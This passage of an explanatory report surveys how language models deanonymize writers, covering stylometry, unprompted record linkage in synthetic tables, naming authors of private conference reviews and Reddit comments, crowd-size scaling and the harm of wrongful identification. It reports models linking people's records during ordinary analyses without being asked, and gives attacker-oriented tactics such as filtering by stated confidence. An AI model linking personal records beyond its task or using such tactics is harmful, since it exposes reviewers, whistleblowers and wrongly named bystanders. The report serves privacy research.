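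Calibration is also difficult for a real attacker. The researchers found the threshold for 99% precision by checking matches against known answers. An attacker could do this with people who link their own accounts, but that threshold might be wrong for people who don't. The main tests also gave every target a true match in the pool, which is rarely the case outside an experiment.

None of this affects the comparison with the older attack, because both methods were tested on the same accounts. Language models made it possible to link accounts from prose, which had almost always failed before. It is much less certain how often this would work against someone trying to stay hidden, and the 45% is better read as an upper estimate for that system.

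### Links that nobody asked for

In the cases so far, the person running the model wanted to identify someone. Ko and colleagues also tested whether models link a person's records while doing another task. They built 60 pairs of synthetic ten-row tables, with one person appearing in both tables of each pair, and anonymised one table in each pair. The tables shared five columns. Three held broad attributes, and two held attributes rare enough to identify the person, such as an unusual number of refunds or a visit to a restricted area.

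Each pair came with three requests. One asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write product reviews also spend more. Another asked the model to find anyone who appeared in both files, for example to check for fraud. The last gave a customer number and asked for that customer's anonymous record. The table shows how often each model identified the shared person at any point in the conversation.

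| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both files | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 linked the person in most cases without being asked to identify anyone, and the links were mostly unnecessary. When Ko and colleagues added an instruction to protect privacy, Claude's linking rate in the ordinary analyses fell from 77% to 7%, while its success at the tasks fell only from 97% to 92%. The tasks may have encouraged linking, since the team kept only those that needed both files, and a careful analyst who compares reviews with spending would naturally try to match the customers. The privacy instruction reduced Claude's success much more when the request was to find a particular customer, from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's success on the same request fell only from 87% to 82%.

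The tables were also much easier to link than real data. They held only 100 possible pairs, exactly one of them true, and no near-duplicates. A link gave a customer number instead of a name, but a company's own analyst can usually look up whose number it is. Disclosure scenarios have long included the honest researcher who recognises a firm by accident. An agent that joins files on its own initiative fits that description, except that it can do so in every analysis it runs.

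## Recognising a writer without any list of candidates

Every linkage attack so far had data to match against, whether a file of film ratings, 89,000 Hacker News accounts or the open web. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, instead gave language models one unsigned text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no search tool, list of names or writing samples, so they could use only what they had learned in training. The best model named the right person for more than half of about 15,000 conference reviews that had never been public.

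### Identifying authors by style

Scholars began measuring style to settle arguments about who wrote old documents. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey, lists disputed works of Shakespeare among the early cases, along with Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the Federalist Papers, which made the method famous. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published these essays under a shared pen name in 1787 and 1788 to argue for the US Constitution, and Hamilton and Madison later claimed to have written the same twelve.

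Mosteller and Wallace counted ordinary words that writers use without thinking. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times in every 1,000 words, and Madison about once in 5,000. If each use were independent, a 2,000-word essay would contain no "upon" 67% of the time if Madison wrote it and 0.25% if Hamilton did, a ratio of about 270. On Fellegi and Sunter's scale, that ratio is a weight of about 8, the same as the matching email address in the worked example of record linkage. Uses of a word tend to cluster, so the true weight is smaller, but the combined evidence from many such words favoured Madison for all twelve essays.

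That problem had two candidates, but once large numbers of people were writing online, researchers tried much longer lists. In 2000 Josyula Rao and Pankaj Rohatgi warned that writing style could expose internet users, after studying 68 people with more than 50 posts each. By 2011 another team was trying to identify authors among 10,000 bloggers. The following year Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the Netflix attack, and colleagues raised the number to 100,000. Their software measured 1,188 features of each post, including letter frequencies, capitalisation and sentence structure, according to *Privacy in Social Media* (2018). It named the right blogger about 20% of the time. When it abstained on doubtful cases, precision rose above 80% but recall fell by half. It could also link two different blogs by the same person.

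Double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities, has also been attacked. Desai and colleagues recount that in 2003 Shawndra Hill and Foster Provost identified papers' authors 40–45% of the time from the citations alone, and that later work reached 73% using both the text and the references. Researchers tend to cite themselves and the same few colleagues, so a reference list is good evidence of who wrote a paper. These attacks identify authors. Reviewers are harder to identify because a review is short and most of the same person's other reviews are also secret.

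All of these methods choose among people whose writing the attacker has already collected. If the true author is missing from the collection, the best they can do is abstain.

### One text and a plain question

Desai and colleagues asked the model for the author's name, or user name for Reddit, and told it to give its best answer even when unsure. They also asked for evidence, with quotations, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They sent every text through the companies' APIs because, in an early run, a coding tool had quoted its account holder's email address when naming the writer.

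Some of their 18,677 texts were private reviews. Of these, 3,342 people wrote 15,136 for the 2020 ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and six researchers contributed 398 of their own. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study who had helped to run that year's conference, had ethics approval to analyse the ICML reviews, and his co-authors never saw them. The other texts were public and appeared online after 22 September 2026, the release date of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested.

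Claude Fable 5.2 did best on every kind of text.

| Texts | Number | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% |
| Public reviews in Nature-family journals | 90 | 78% |
| All public journal reviews, including those 90 | 1,559 | 21.4% |
| New papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% |
| New stories and novel extracts | 206 | 32.0% |
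| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% |

A correct answer for a paper meant naming any one of its co-authors, which makes papers easier than the other texts.

The score for public reviews is low because chatbots wrote many of them, and those reviews contain much less that identifies the reviewer. Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39% of the rest.

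Random guessing is very unlikely to explain these results. ICML published a list of 3,672 reviewers, and a name drawn from it at random would be right less than once in 3,000 tries. The models couldn't have memorised who wrote the private reviews, because nobody had ever published that. Memorisation is almost as easy to rule out for the new public texts. Fable 5.2 came out after the researchers had finished collecting them, but its training data ends in June 2026. Opus 5.5 came out before any of them were written, and it still named 17% of the Reddit commenters.

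The Reddit figure needs more care because it counts comments rather than people, and the most active users are easier to name and wrote more of the comments. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once. Desai and colleagues also kept only comments of at least 200 words, which is long for Reddit, and chose 32 forums likely to contain long comments.

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Among the private reviews, it named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter notes in which a senior reviewer summarises the other reviews.

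### What gives a writer away

The clearest clue is self-citation. In 106 of the public reviews, the reviewer asked the authors to discuss the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these, against 17% of the others. Part of the gap comes from the AI-generated reviews, which almost nobody could attribute. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 76% on reviews with a self-citation and 12.5% on those without, but the second figure rises to 25% if only human-written reviews are counted. Because self-citation is rare, about three quarters of Fable 5.2's correct names came from reviews that contained none, so a conference that banned it would stop only a minority of these identifications.

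Topic matters as well, since few people work on any one problem. To measure its effect, the team took 34 recent papers that Pangram judged human-written, gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords for each, and asked it to name two researchers who work on that problem. At least one was a co-author for 12% of the papers. The share rose to 53% when the model had the title and abstract, and to 76% when it had the full text and had to say who wrote it. Topic alone therefore explains little of the model's accuracy, though the abstract doesn't isolate topic because it is also partly a sample of the authors' prose. A review's topic should be a weaker clue than a paper's, because many more people are qualified to review a paper than wrote it.

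The models' stated reasons usually combine several clues. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of one article in *Nature Sustainability* from three clues. The reviewer had written "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", took a specialist's position on whether economic growth makes countries happier in the long run, and used British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. Many people fit any one of these, but very few fit all three. For a new story in *The New Yorker* on a theme that its well-known author often returns to, the deciding clues were broken sentences without subjects and menacing speech without quotation marks. The linkage theory describes the reviewer's case well, because each detail is a quasi-identifier and the weights add up.

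Fable 5.2 more often cited technical arguments or references to earlier work when it identified an ICML reviewer correctly, and tended to comment on the review's layout when it was wrong. The factual claims in such explanations are mostly true. Gemini 4 Argon used Google searches to check 5,414 claims that four of the models, itself included, had made about reviews, and found support for 96% of them. But a model could recognise a writer first and then look for evidence, so the accuracy of these claims does not show that the stated reasons led to the name.

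### Familiarity

A model's ability to recognise a writer depends more on how much of their writing it was trained on than on how distinctive their style is. With enough signed text, a model can associate a name with particular interests and habits. Desai and colleagues counted each Reddit user's posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year.

| Activity in the past year | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 |
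|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

Fable 5.2 also did better in some forums than others, identifying the writer of 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train on more programming discussion because it makes models better at coding. If so, a writer's risk of being identified depends partly on commercial decisions that the writer never hears about.

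Fiction shows the same pattern. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 4% of stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, and of all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000 ratings there.

The researchers could not inspect the training data, so they gave a model only a name or user name and had it rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, and of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown. Given one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it did not, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time. Ranking accounts by their recent activity puts the identified one first 78% of the time. Among ICML reviewers,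 how often a name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text, was a weaker guide (a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy), and counts of papers and citations were weaker still.

Another experiment tested more directly what the model has stored. Given only the user name and forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts. It then tried, separately, to name the author of each imitation. For the 166 accounts that it both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, it recognised its own imitation 45% of the time. It recognised none of its imitations of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor could identify. So the model has stored enough about some users to imitate their writing as well as recognise it, and someone could use it to impersonate them. But the same model judged the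 imitations, and people who know the user might not be fooled.

More reasoning mostly helps with writers whom a model knows slightly. It hardly helps with strangers.

### How far an attacker can trust the answer

A guessed name is of little use to an attacker who cannot tell good guesses from bad ones. Fable 5.2's stated confidence separates the two fairly well. On the public texts, about a quarter of its answers had a stated confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right.

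Out of 1,000 such texts, Fable 5.2 names the right person for about 270 and the wrong person for most of the others. If an attacker keeps only answers with at least 25% confidence, about 250 names remain, roughly 218 right and 32 wrong. This removes a fifth of the correct names and nearly all the wrong ones. In the terms used for the earlier attacks, that is 22% recall at 87% precision, without a candidate pool.

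Fable 5.2's stated confidence understated how often it was right. It gave only 27% confidence for the wellbeing researcher, but its answers with similar confidence were nearly always right. Across all answers, its stated confidence averaged 17% and its accuracy was 27%. Only 0.3% of its answers were very confident and wrong. How well stated confidence matches accuracy depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, stated 43% confidence on average and was right about 5% of the time.

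A second way to check the model's answers is to ask the same question several times. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 about each Reddit comment five times. It gave the same name in all five runs for 32.6% of the comments, and that name was correct for 25% of all comments, so an attacker who kept only the unanimous answers would have a precision of about 77%. Most wrong answers changed from run to run, as one would expect if the model was guessing.

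These results answer one of the doubts about the tests by Lermen and colleagues, in which nearly every target had a match in the pool. Here the model did not know many of the writers, so they had no match, and the threshold still worked. But Desai and colleagues tested it on their own mixture of journal reviews, papers, stories and long comments, and a collection with fewer recognisable writers would give lower precision at the same threshold.

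### Rewriting the text

Writers whose style identifies them might ask a model to change it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the content and meaning the same. They then tested whether Opus 5.5 and Argon could name the authors.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41% | about 15% |
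| Public reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 21–24% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting protected private reviewers best, cutting identifications by nearly two thirds, which suggests that much of the evidence was in their wording. Identifications from papers and stories barely fell. A rewritten paper keeps its method, results and citations, and a rewritten story keeps its characters and plot. Most writers the model knew very well also remained identifiable. Opus 5.5 named the writer for 32 of 34 stories by such writers, and for an average of 27.5 after rewriting.

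The test did not use Fable 5.2 to name the writers. Fable 5.2 identified the writer for nearly twice as many of the original Reddit comments as Opus 5.5 did, so the rewritten texts are probably less safe against it than these figures indicate.

In disclosure-control terms, rewriting a text to remove its style coarsens one set of quasi-identifiers and leaves the others in place. For example, a review stripped of every trace of style still contains the reviewer's opinion of the paper.

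### Peer review

Reviewers rely on anonymity because a junior researcher may have to reject a senior one's paper. An author with a bad review is the person most likely to want the reviewer's name, and already knows which conference sent the review. Desai and colleagues tested this situation on 2,000 of the ICML reviews by giving Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of reviewers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84% because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. The model correctly identified about nine in ten of the reviewers who were on it.

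Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, asks philosophers what would follow if such identification became routine. He doubts that many more reviewers will sign their reviews, because signing is mostly a privilege of senior people, and he does not expect universities to rely on curious authors restraining themselves. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks anonymous peer review will not survive. A commenter on his article is less worried, arguing that blind review already depends partly on an honour system, because philosophers often post drafts and present papers before submitting them, and reviewers could usually find out who wrote a paper if they tried.

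That reply is reasonable for authors. Reviewers differ because they do not post drafts of their reviews or present them at conferences, and until recently an author who guessed a reviewer's identity had no way to check. An honour system also works less well when the author tempted to break it has just had a paper rejected.

### When the agent has to find its own candidates

Comparison with a weaker system shows what trained-in knowledge adds. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that reads an unsigned news article and notes its topic, date and likely publisher. The agent then searches the web for journalists who might have written it, collects samples of their work and compares each sample with the article. The comparison combines traditional measurements, such as average sentence length, punctuation counts and the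 share of words used only once, with a language model's judgement of how similar the two texts are.

The weak point was the search for candidates, which the agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. When it listed 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 articles, the list included the true author for 1.2% of the articles. With 100 names, the figure was 21.1%. Comparing styles cannot identify an author who is not on the list, and all three matching methods that Zhang and Zhang tried scored zero at naming authors from an unrestricted search.

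They then loaded a database with other articles by many journalists, leaving some authors out on purpose. The true author now appeared among 20 names for 78.1% of articles and among 100 names for 93.1%. The database came from the same news collections as the test articles, so it matched them much better than anything an outsider would be likely to gather.

The measurements of style helped modestly. In a simpler test, the agent had to decide whether one particular journalist had written an article, and half the articles were that journalist's. With ten samples to compare, it scored 0.645 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The methods without measurements scored about 0.5. But on the usual definition of F1, answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, so this is weak evidence that the agent could recognise anyone.

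Fable 5.2 needs no such database because training has already given it a rough equivalent, covering anyone who has published enough under one name.

### Auxiliary information inside the tool

The Census Bureau could test its disclosure scenario by running the marketing-file match itself. A reviewer or forum user cannot run a similar test on a language model, because the auxiliary information is stored in billions of parameters and nobody can read off which writers it covers.

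The best check available to a writer is to give a model their user name and ask it to rate how well it knows them. This familiarity rating is informative but errs in both directions. Of the 565 Reddit accounts in the imitation test, Opus 5.5 rated 385 as familiar but could identify only 166 of those from real comments. It also identified 31 accounts that it had not rated as familiar. One model's rating also helps predict how well another model will do, but newer models have recognised more writers, so a writer with a low rating today may still be recognised later.

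Writers also cannot withdraw their old posts from models already trained on them, though deleting the posts may keep them out of future training data. In a conventional linkage attack, the target can at least ask a website to take down the page that the attacker would match against.

Differential privacy compares results with and without one person's records, which helps to show whose data make an identification possible. Writers whom a model does not know roughly represent the case without those records, and models hardly ever name them. So most of these identifications depend on the person's own earlier writing, whereas interpreting the post about the school holidays needed only common knowledge. Training with differential privacy could in principle limit this kind of recognition, but the limit would have to cover everything a person wrote. If it covered single comments, each with an ε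 of 0.01, a user with 500 comments would have a combined ε of 5, which is a weak guarantee. A limit strong enough to hide such a user would also stop the model learning how famous novelists write.

The risk of identification grows over time, because an unsigned text stays the same while the tools improve. ICML's reviewers wrote their reviews in 2020, when a sensible disclosure scenario would have focused on leaked files and careless self-citation. A model released six years later named the writers of more than half of those reviews.

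## Crowd size and base rates: from a test set to the whole internet

Experimenters choose how many candidates an attack searches, and they usually make sure the right one is among them. An attacker on the open internet has neither advantage. Suppose the clues in someone's posts fit one person in 10,000. In a firm of 500 people, the writer is probably the only one who fits. In a city of a million, about 100 other people also fit, so an attacker who picks one match at random has about a 1% chance of being right. The writer may also live in a different city, and then every match is the wrong person.

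### A formula for larger crowds

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, derived a formula for projecting results from a small test onto a larger crowd. They sort people into groups, here called types, whose members look the same in the attacker's evidence. As in Skinner's measure for survey files, the attacker's chance of identifying each person is one divided by the number of people of that type. Averaged over everyone, the share of people correctly identified (κ) equals the number of types divided by the number of people. The coarsened clinic table had six patients and two types, so an attacker matching all six would get two right on average.

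The projection therefore depends on how quickly new types appear as the crowd grows. Rocher and colleagues model this with a Pitman–Yor process, which ecologists also use to estimate numbers of species. People join the crowd one at a time. If the first n people include K types, the next person belongs to a new type with probability (α + dK) ÷ (n + α). A large α makes nearly all the early arrivals distinct, and a d close to 1 means that new types keep appearing even in a very large crowd. The expected share correctly identified is then

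κ(n) = (1 ÷ nd) × [Γ(1 + α) × Γ(n + d + α) ÷ (Γ(d + α) × Γ(n + α)) − α]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For a crowd of one, the formula gives 100%.

Rocher and colleagues convert α and d into two quantities that are easier to interpret. The entropy, h, is the average number of bits the evidence carries about a person. The tail complexity, γ, describes how unevenly people are spread over the types. At γ = −1 all types are equally common. Near γ = 1 some types are very common and many people belong to very rare ones, so accuracy falls slowly as the crowd grows.

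The formula predicts that 40 bits of evidence would identify 99% of the world's population at γ = 0 but only 45% at γ = 1. The rule of thumb that 33 bits single out anyone on Earth ignores γ, in effect assuming that all types are equally common. Across 400 tabular datasets, an estimate based on entropy alone was typically off by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the two-parameter formula.

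To fit the formula, an analyst needs the attack's score at two or more crowd sizes. Software then finds the h and γ that best fit those scores, giving larger crowds more weight because their scores are more reliable. Rocher and colleagues give the example of an attack that identifies 99% of people in a crowd of 100 and 80% in a crowd of 1,000. They project 21% in a crowd of 10,000. A straight line through the first two scores, with crowd size on a log scale, would give 61%.

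The collapse is easier to understand if we sort people into types whose members look alike. About 2,200 equally common types would produce nearly the same three scores. A thousand people leave most of those types empty, so most newcomers are still distinct. Ten thousand people fill almost all of them, so nearly every newcomer after that looks like someone already there.

### The forecast for authorship

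For writing, Rocher and colleagues used results from *Siamese Networks for Large-Scale Author Identification* (Saedi and Dras, 2019). Saedi and Dras trained a neural network to judge whether two passages of fan fiction had the same author. The stories came from five fictional worlds, including Harry Potter's, so that topic would reveal little about the author. In the test, the network received one passage and a set of others, exactly one of which was by the same author. None of the test authors had appeared in its training data. It chose the right passage 93% of the time among 100 authors and 78% among 500.

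Rocher and colleagues fitted these scores with a γ of 0.33 and concluded that the method's effectiveness falls quickly once the crowd exceeds 100 to 1,000 people. They contrast it with a facial-recognition system that does about as well among 100 people but has a γ of 1.0. According to the formula, that system would still identify 62% of people from one photograph among all 7.53 billion humans.

Setting α to 166.5 and d to 0.69 reproduces both fan-fiction scores and the published γ. With those values, the formula gives 68% among 1,000 authors, 39% among 10,000 and 10% among a million. Beyond 10,000, each tenfold increase in the crowd roughly halves the share.

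The number of people identified still grows with the crowd, from about 680 out of 1,000 to nearly 100,000 out of a million. Rocher and colleagues expect that searching for an author among all of a country's internet users might work only for a few outliers with particular styles or topics. They also warn that a low average does not make a release safe, because an average of 5% still means some people are identifiable.

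The forecast for writing is much less certain than the formula's record elsewhere suggests. When Rocher and colleagues fitted authorship results for up to 50 authors and projected them to 500, the typical error was 10.8 points. A random guess between zero and the last measured score would have been off by 13 points. Across all the machine-learning methods they tested, the typical error rose to 23 points when the crowd grew a thousandfold, and the increase from 500 authors to a million is two-thousandfold. The 10% is therefore a rough guess, though a steep fall from 78% is likely.

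The starting scores were also among the network's best. Saedi and Dras tested the network on another collection, in which an author's two texts always came from different fictional worlds. There it picked the right author from 100 candidates 48% of the time, even though the texts were much longer.

A small crowd doesn't help an attacker who has no useful evidence. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested open models by giving them a text and a list of candidates' names, with no writing samples. The best model, Gemma, was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with 15, compared with 33% and 7% for random guessing.

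### Measurements up to 89,000 candidates

Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of crowd size by increasing the candidate pool from 1,000 accounts to all 89,000 in their test linking LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. They then fitted a straight line to recall against the log of pool size and extended it to project recall in larger pools. They did the same for the split Reddit histories, using pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The table shows these results beside the fan-fiction forecast, with projections marked "proj."

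| People in the pool | Fan fiction, share correct | LinkedIn to Hacker News, recall at 90% precision | Reddit histories, recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 68% (proj.) | 68% | – |
| 10,000 | 39% (proj.) | – | 67% |
| 89,000 | 20% (proj.) | 55% | – |
| 1 million | 10% (proj.) | 45% (proj.) | 35% (proj.) |

The fan-fiction and LinkedIn columns both start at 68% for 1,000 people, then diverge quickly. The real gap is wider than it looks, because the fan-fiction network had to give an answer every time, while the other attacks had to reach 90% precision.

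At 99% precision, Lermen and colleagues report two recall figures for the full pool of 89,000: 45.1% in the main comparison and 33.0% in the pool-size test. The most likely explanation is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before answering. In the main comparison, using high effort for the final check of each match gave 45.1% recall, while low effort gave 36.0%, much closer to the pool-size result. At 90% precision the two settings were nearly equal, at 54.2% and 55.0%, so the difference would show only at the stricter threshold. The remaining three points may be variation between runs, since the scores for embedding search alone also differ slightly between the two tests. If this is right, the pool-size test measures the low-effort attack and understates the high-effort attack's recall at 99% precision.

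### Why the forecast and the measurements differ

Fan fiction set in a shared world leaves the network little to use except style, whereas a Hacker News history can reveal an employer, a city, a programming language and an unusual hobby, and few people share all four.

Lookalikes may also explain only a small part of the failures in the LinkedIn test. The attack missed about a third of its targets even with only 1,000 candidates. Many of the missed accounts probably reveal too little to match in a crowd of any size, while most of the others probably reveal so much that adding another 88,000 candidates makes little difference. The scaling formula fits such a mixture poorly because it assumes that everyone becomes identifiable when the crowd is small enough.

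The composition of the crowd also matters, because the formula assumes that newcomers come from the same population as the people already there. Hacker News users are mostly interested in technology, so they resemble one another more than a million randomly chosen people would. A pool of a million software engineers, however, would contain many more lookalikes for each target.

The authorship forecast also applies to one network from 2019. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 names the account behind 31% of long Reddit comments without a pool of candidates, so the expectation that only a few outliers would be exposed is already out of date for active Reddit users.

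### How far to trust a straight line

The Reddit line falls by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool. It is a convenient summary of a few measurements, but it cannot hold at every pool size because a share must be between 0% and 100%. The line would give more than 100% for a pool of ten and reach zero at a pool somewhat above 100 million.

Lermen and colleagues left their result for ten candidates out of the Reddit fit to avoid overestimating the attack, which was sensible because including it would have flattened the line. The result also suggests that recall falls slowly in small pools and faster in larger ones, in which case extending a straight line to larger pools would overestimate recall.

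The LinkedIn projection also depends on how the line is drawn. A line through the results at 1,000 and 89,000 gives 48% at a million and 35% at 100 million. The team's steeper line gives 45% and 27%.

The attack's design is another reason to expect a steeper fall. In the LinkedIn test, the reasoning models receive only the 100 candidates that the embedding search ranks highest. As the pool grows, more lookalikes push true matches off this shortlist. Embedding search alone fell from 48% recall to 27% between 1,000 and 89,000 candidates, and the team's trend line projects about 12% at a million. An attacker can lengthen the shortlist but must pay for the model to process the extra candidates.

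Lermen and colleagues conclude that with enough computing power the method would already scale to entire platforms. They have shown this for Hacker News, which has roughly 89,000 active accounts. The 45% projected for a pool of a million is plausible because that is only eleven times the largest pool they tested. The Reddit figure extends a hundred times beyond the tested size on the basis of three measurements, and they call it a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error. A projection to 100 million is little more than a guess.

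### When most targets have no match

In a real search, some targets are not in the pool at all, since the owner of a Reddit account may have no LinkedIn profile. The base rate, π, is the share of targets who do have a match. To calculate precision from it, Lermen and colleagues use three other rates:

- c, the correct-match rate, is another name for recall.
- w, the wrong-match rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the attack names someone else.
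- f, the false-alarm rate, is the share of targets without a match for whom it names anyone at all.

Out of N targets, πN have a match. The attack names the right person for πNc of them and the wrong person for πNw. The other (1 − π)N targets produce (1 − π)Nf names, all wrong. Dividing the right names by all the names, N cancels out:

precision = πc ÷ [πc + πw + (1 − π)f]

Take an invented attack with c = 0.50, w = 0.02 and f = 0.001, and run it on a million targets.

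| Targets with a match | Right names | Wrong names, match exists | Wrong names, no match exists | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 200 | 990 | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 2 | 1,000 | 5% |

The attack has the same 50% recall and one-in-a-thousand false-alarm rate in every row. But in the last row, there are 10,000 times as many people who can cause a false alarm as people whom the attack could correctly name, so false alarms outnumber correct identifications. A test in which everyone has a match cannot reveal this problem, because it doesn't measure f.

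A larger crowd lowers precision further. If each stranger in the pool has a small, independent chance of passing the attacker's threshold, a pool ten times larger produces about ten times as many false alarms. Raising f from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers precision in the middle row from 81% to 33%, even if the other two rates stay the same.

### The 9% that survives

Lermen and colleagues measured these rates on Reddit by adding 5,000 targets who had no match among the 10,000 candidates. They used the formula to calculate recall at 90% precision for different base rates. They had to leave out the tournament stage, which weakened the attack. Recall was 48% when every target had a match and still about 9% when only one in 10,000 did.

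To achieve that, the attacker needs an extremely strict threshold. If 100 of a million targets have a match, 9% recall means nine correct names, and 90% precision then allows only one wrong name. The false-alarm rate must therefore be about one in a million, a thousand times lower than in the invented attack.

A test with 5,000 targets that have no match cannot confirm a rate that low. A single false alarm would mean a rate of one in 5,000, or 200 wrong names per million, and a precision of about 4%. The published 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which the attack gave no name for any of the 5,000. But an attack with a true false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would also produce no false alarms in the same test about 61% of the time. On a million targets, it would give about 100 wrong names and nine right ones, a precision of 8%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below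 one in a million would take a test on about three million such targets that produced no false alarms.

The experiment shows that some people are very distinctive. With a threshold strict enough to reject all 5,000 targets who had no match, the attack still correctly matched about 450 of the 5,000 who had one. The claim that nine in ten names would be right when matches are much rarer than in this test remains untested.

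Attackers also rarely know the base rate, which depends on what they are looking for. Someone trying to identify the owner of every account on a website faces a huge crowd and may find that few accounts have a match. A manager who knows that an anonymous complaint came from one of 40 employees faces a tiny crowd and a base rate near 100%. The same model, given the same posts, could pose little risk in the first search but identify the writer in the second. People who already know a writer, often the people the writer is hiding from, are therefore a greater danger than the figures for the whole internet suggest.

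### Naming the wrong person

Precision, usually treated as a measure of the attacker's success, also determines how many bystanders the attack wrongly names. In the last row of the invented example, the attack correctly names 50 writers and wrongly names about 1,000 other people. These people may never have posted anything anonymously. They only need a public profile that resembles a writer's, so being careful about what they write under a pseudonym would not have protected them.

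These errors are also hard to recognise, because the attack picks whoever fits best. The wrong person will often live in the right town and have the right job, so checking those details will seem to confirm the accusation. The accused then has to prove that they did not write something, which is difficult without knowing who did.

Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Rocher and colleagues point out that a system that is right about 99% of people still misidentifies 1%, possibly always members of the same group. When the system identifies people from text, that group might be a small profession or a close-knit immigrant community, whose members share enough details to be mistaken for one another. A single precision figure for the whole test would not show that the errors were concentrated in one group.

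Critics of the Census Bureau's reconstruction experiment argued that the tables were safer because an intruder could not tell true inferences from false ones. The same uncertainty gives pseudonymous writers some protection. When only 5% of the names on a list are right, the real writers can plausibly deny that they belong there. But this protects them only from people who care whether they have the right person. A harasser could send threats to everyone on the list, and an employer who wants to avoid trouble might quietly reject them all.

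Better precision reduces the number of people wrongly accused but can make things worse for each of them. Few people would believe a list that is mostly wrong; if nine names in ten are right, readers have good reason to believe any one accusation, and the person wrongly named will find it much harder to persuade them otherwise. The 90% precision that researchers use to compare attacks is therefore a poor standard for deciding whether to act against someone.

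How much error is tolerable depends on what happens to the people named. A wrong match does an advertiser little harm. Rocher and colleagues warn that identification errors have severe consequences in hospitals, humanitarian aid and border control, where organisations often deploy such systems without enough scrutiny of their performance outside test conditions. Errors are also severe when an employer is looking for a whistleblower or a government is looking for a dissident. Researchers can check a match because they already know the right answer. Anyone else needs evidence that the attack did not use, such as a record of who was logged in when the post appeared, and can easily skip that check when the name seems to fit.

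## Stronger models, more reasoning and lower cost

Each precision and recall figure so far comes from one attack using one model. An attacker can replace the model without changing anything else, or pay for it to reason longer. A text's reidentification risk therefore depends on the tools available when someone attacks it.

### Differences between models

On the available tests, newer models are only slightly better at inferring personal facts. GPT-4 did best of the nine models that Staab and colleagues tried in 2023. On SynthPAI, a set of synthetic comments, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on all eight attributes, but by an average of 2.4 points. Khan and colleagues reran the 2023 method in September 2026 with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to keep the comparison with earlier methods fair.

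These tests had little room to show improvement, because they count only facts that a human reader also found, and GPT-4 already got 95% of those right within three guesses on the real Reddit profiles.

Models differ much more in how well they name the author of a single text. Desai and colleagues gave the same texts to five models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and the table shows the share of authors that each model named correctly.

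| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Private reviews | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Public reviews | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Papers | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
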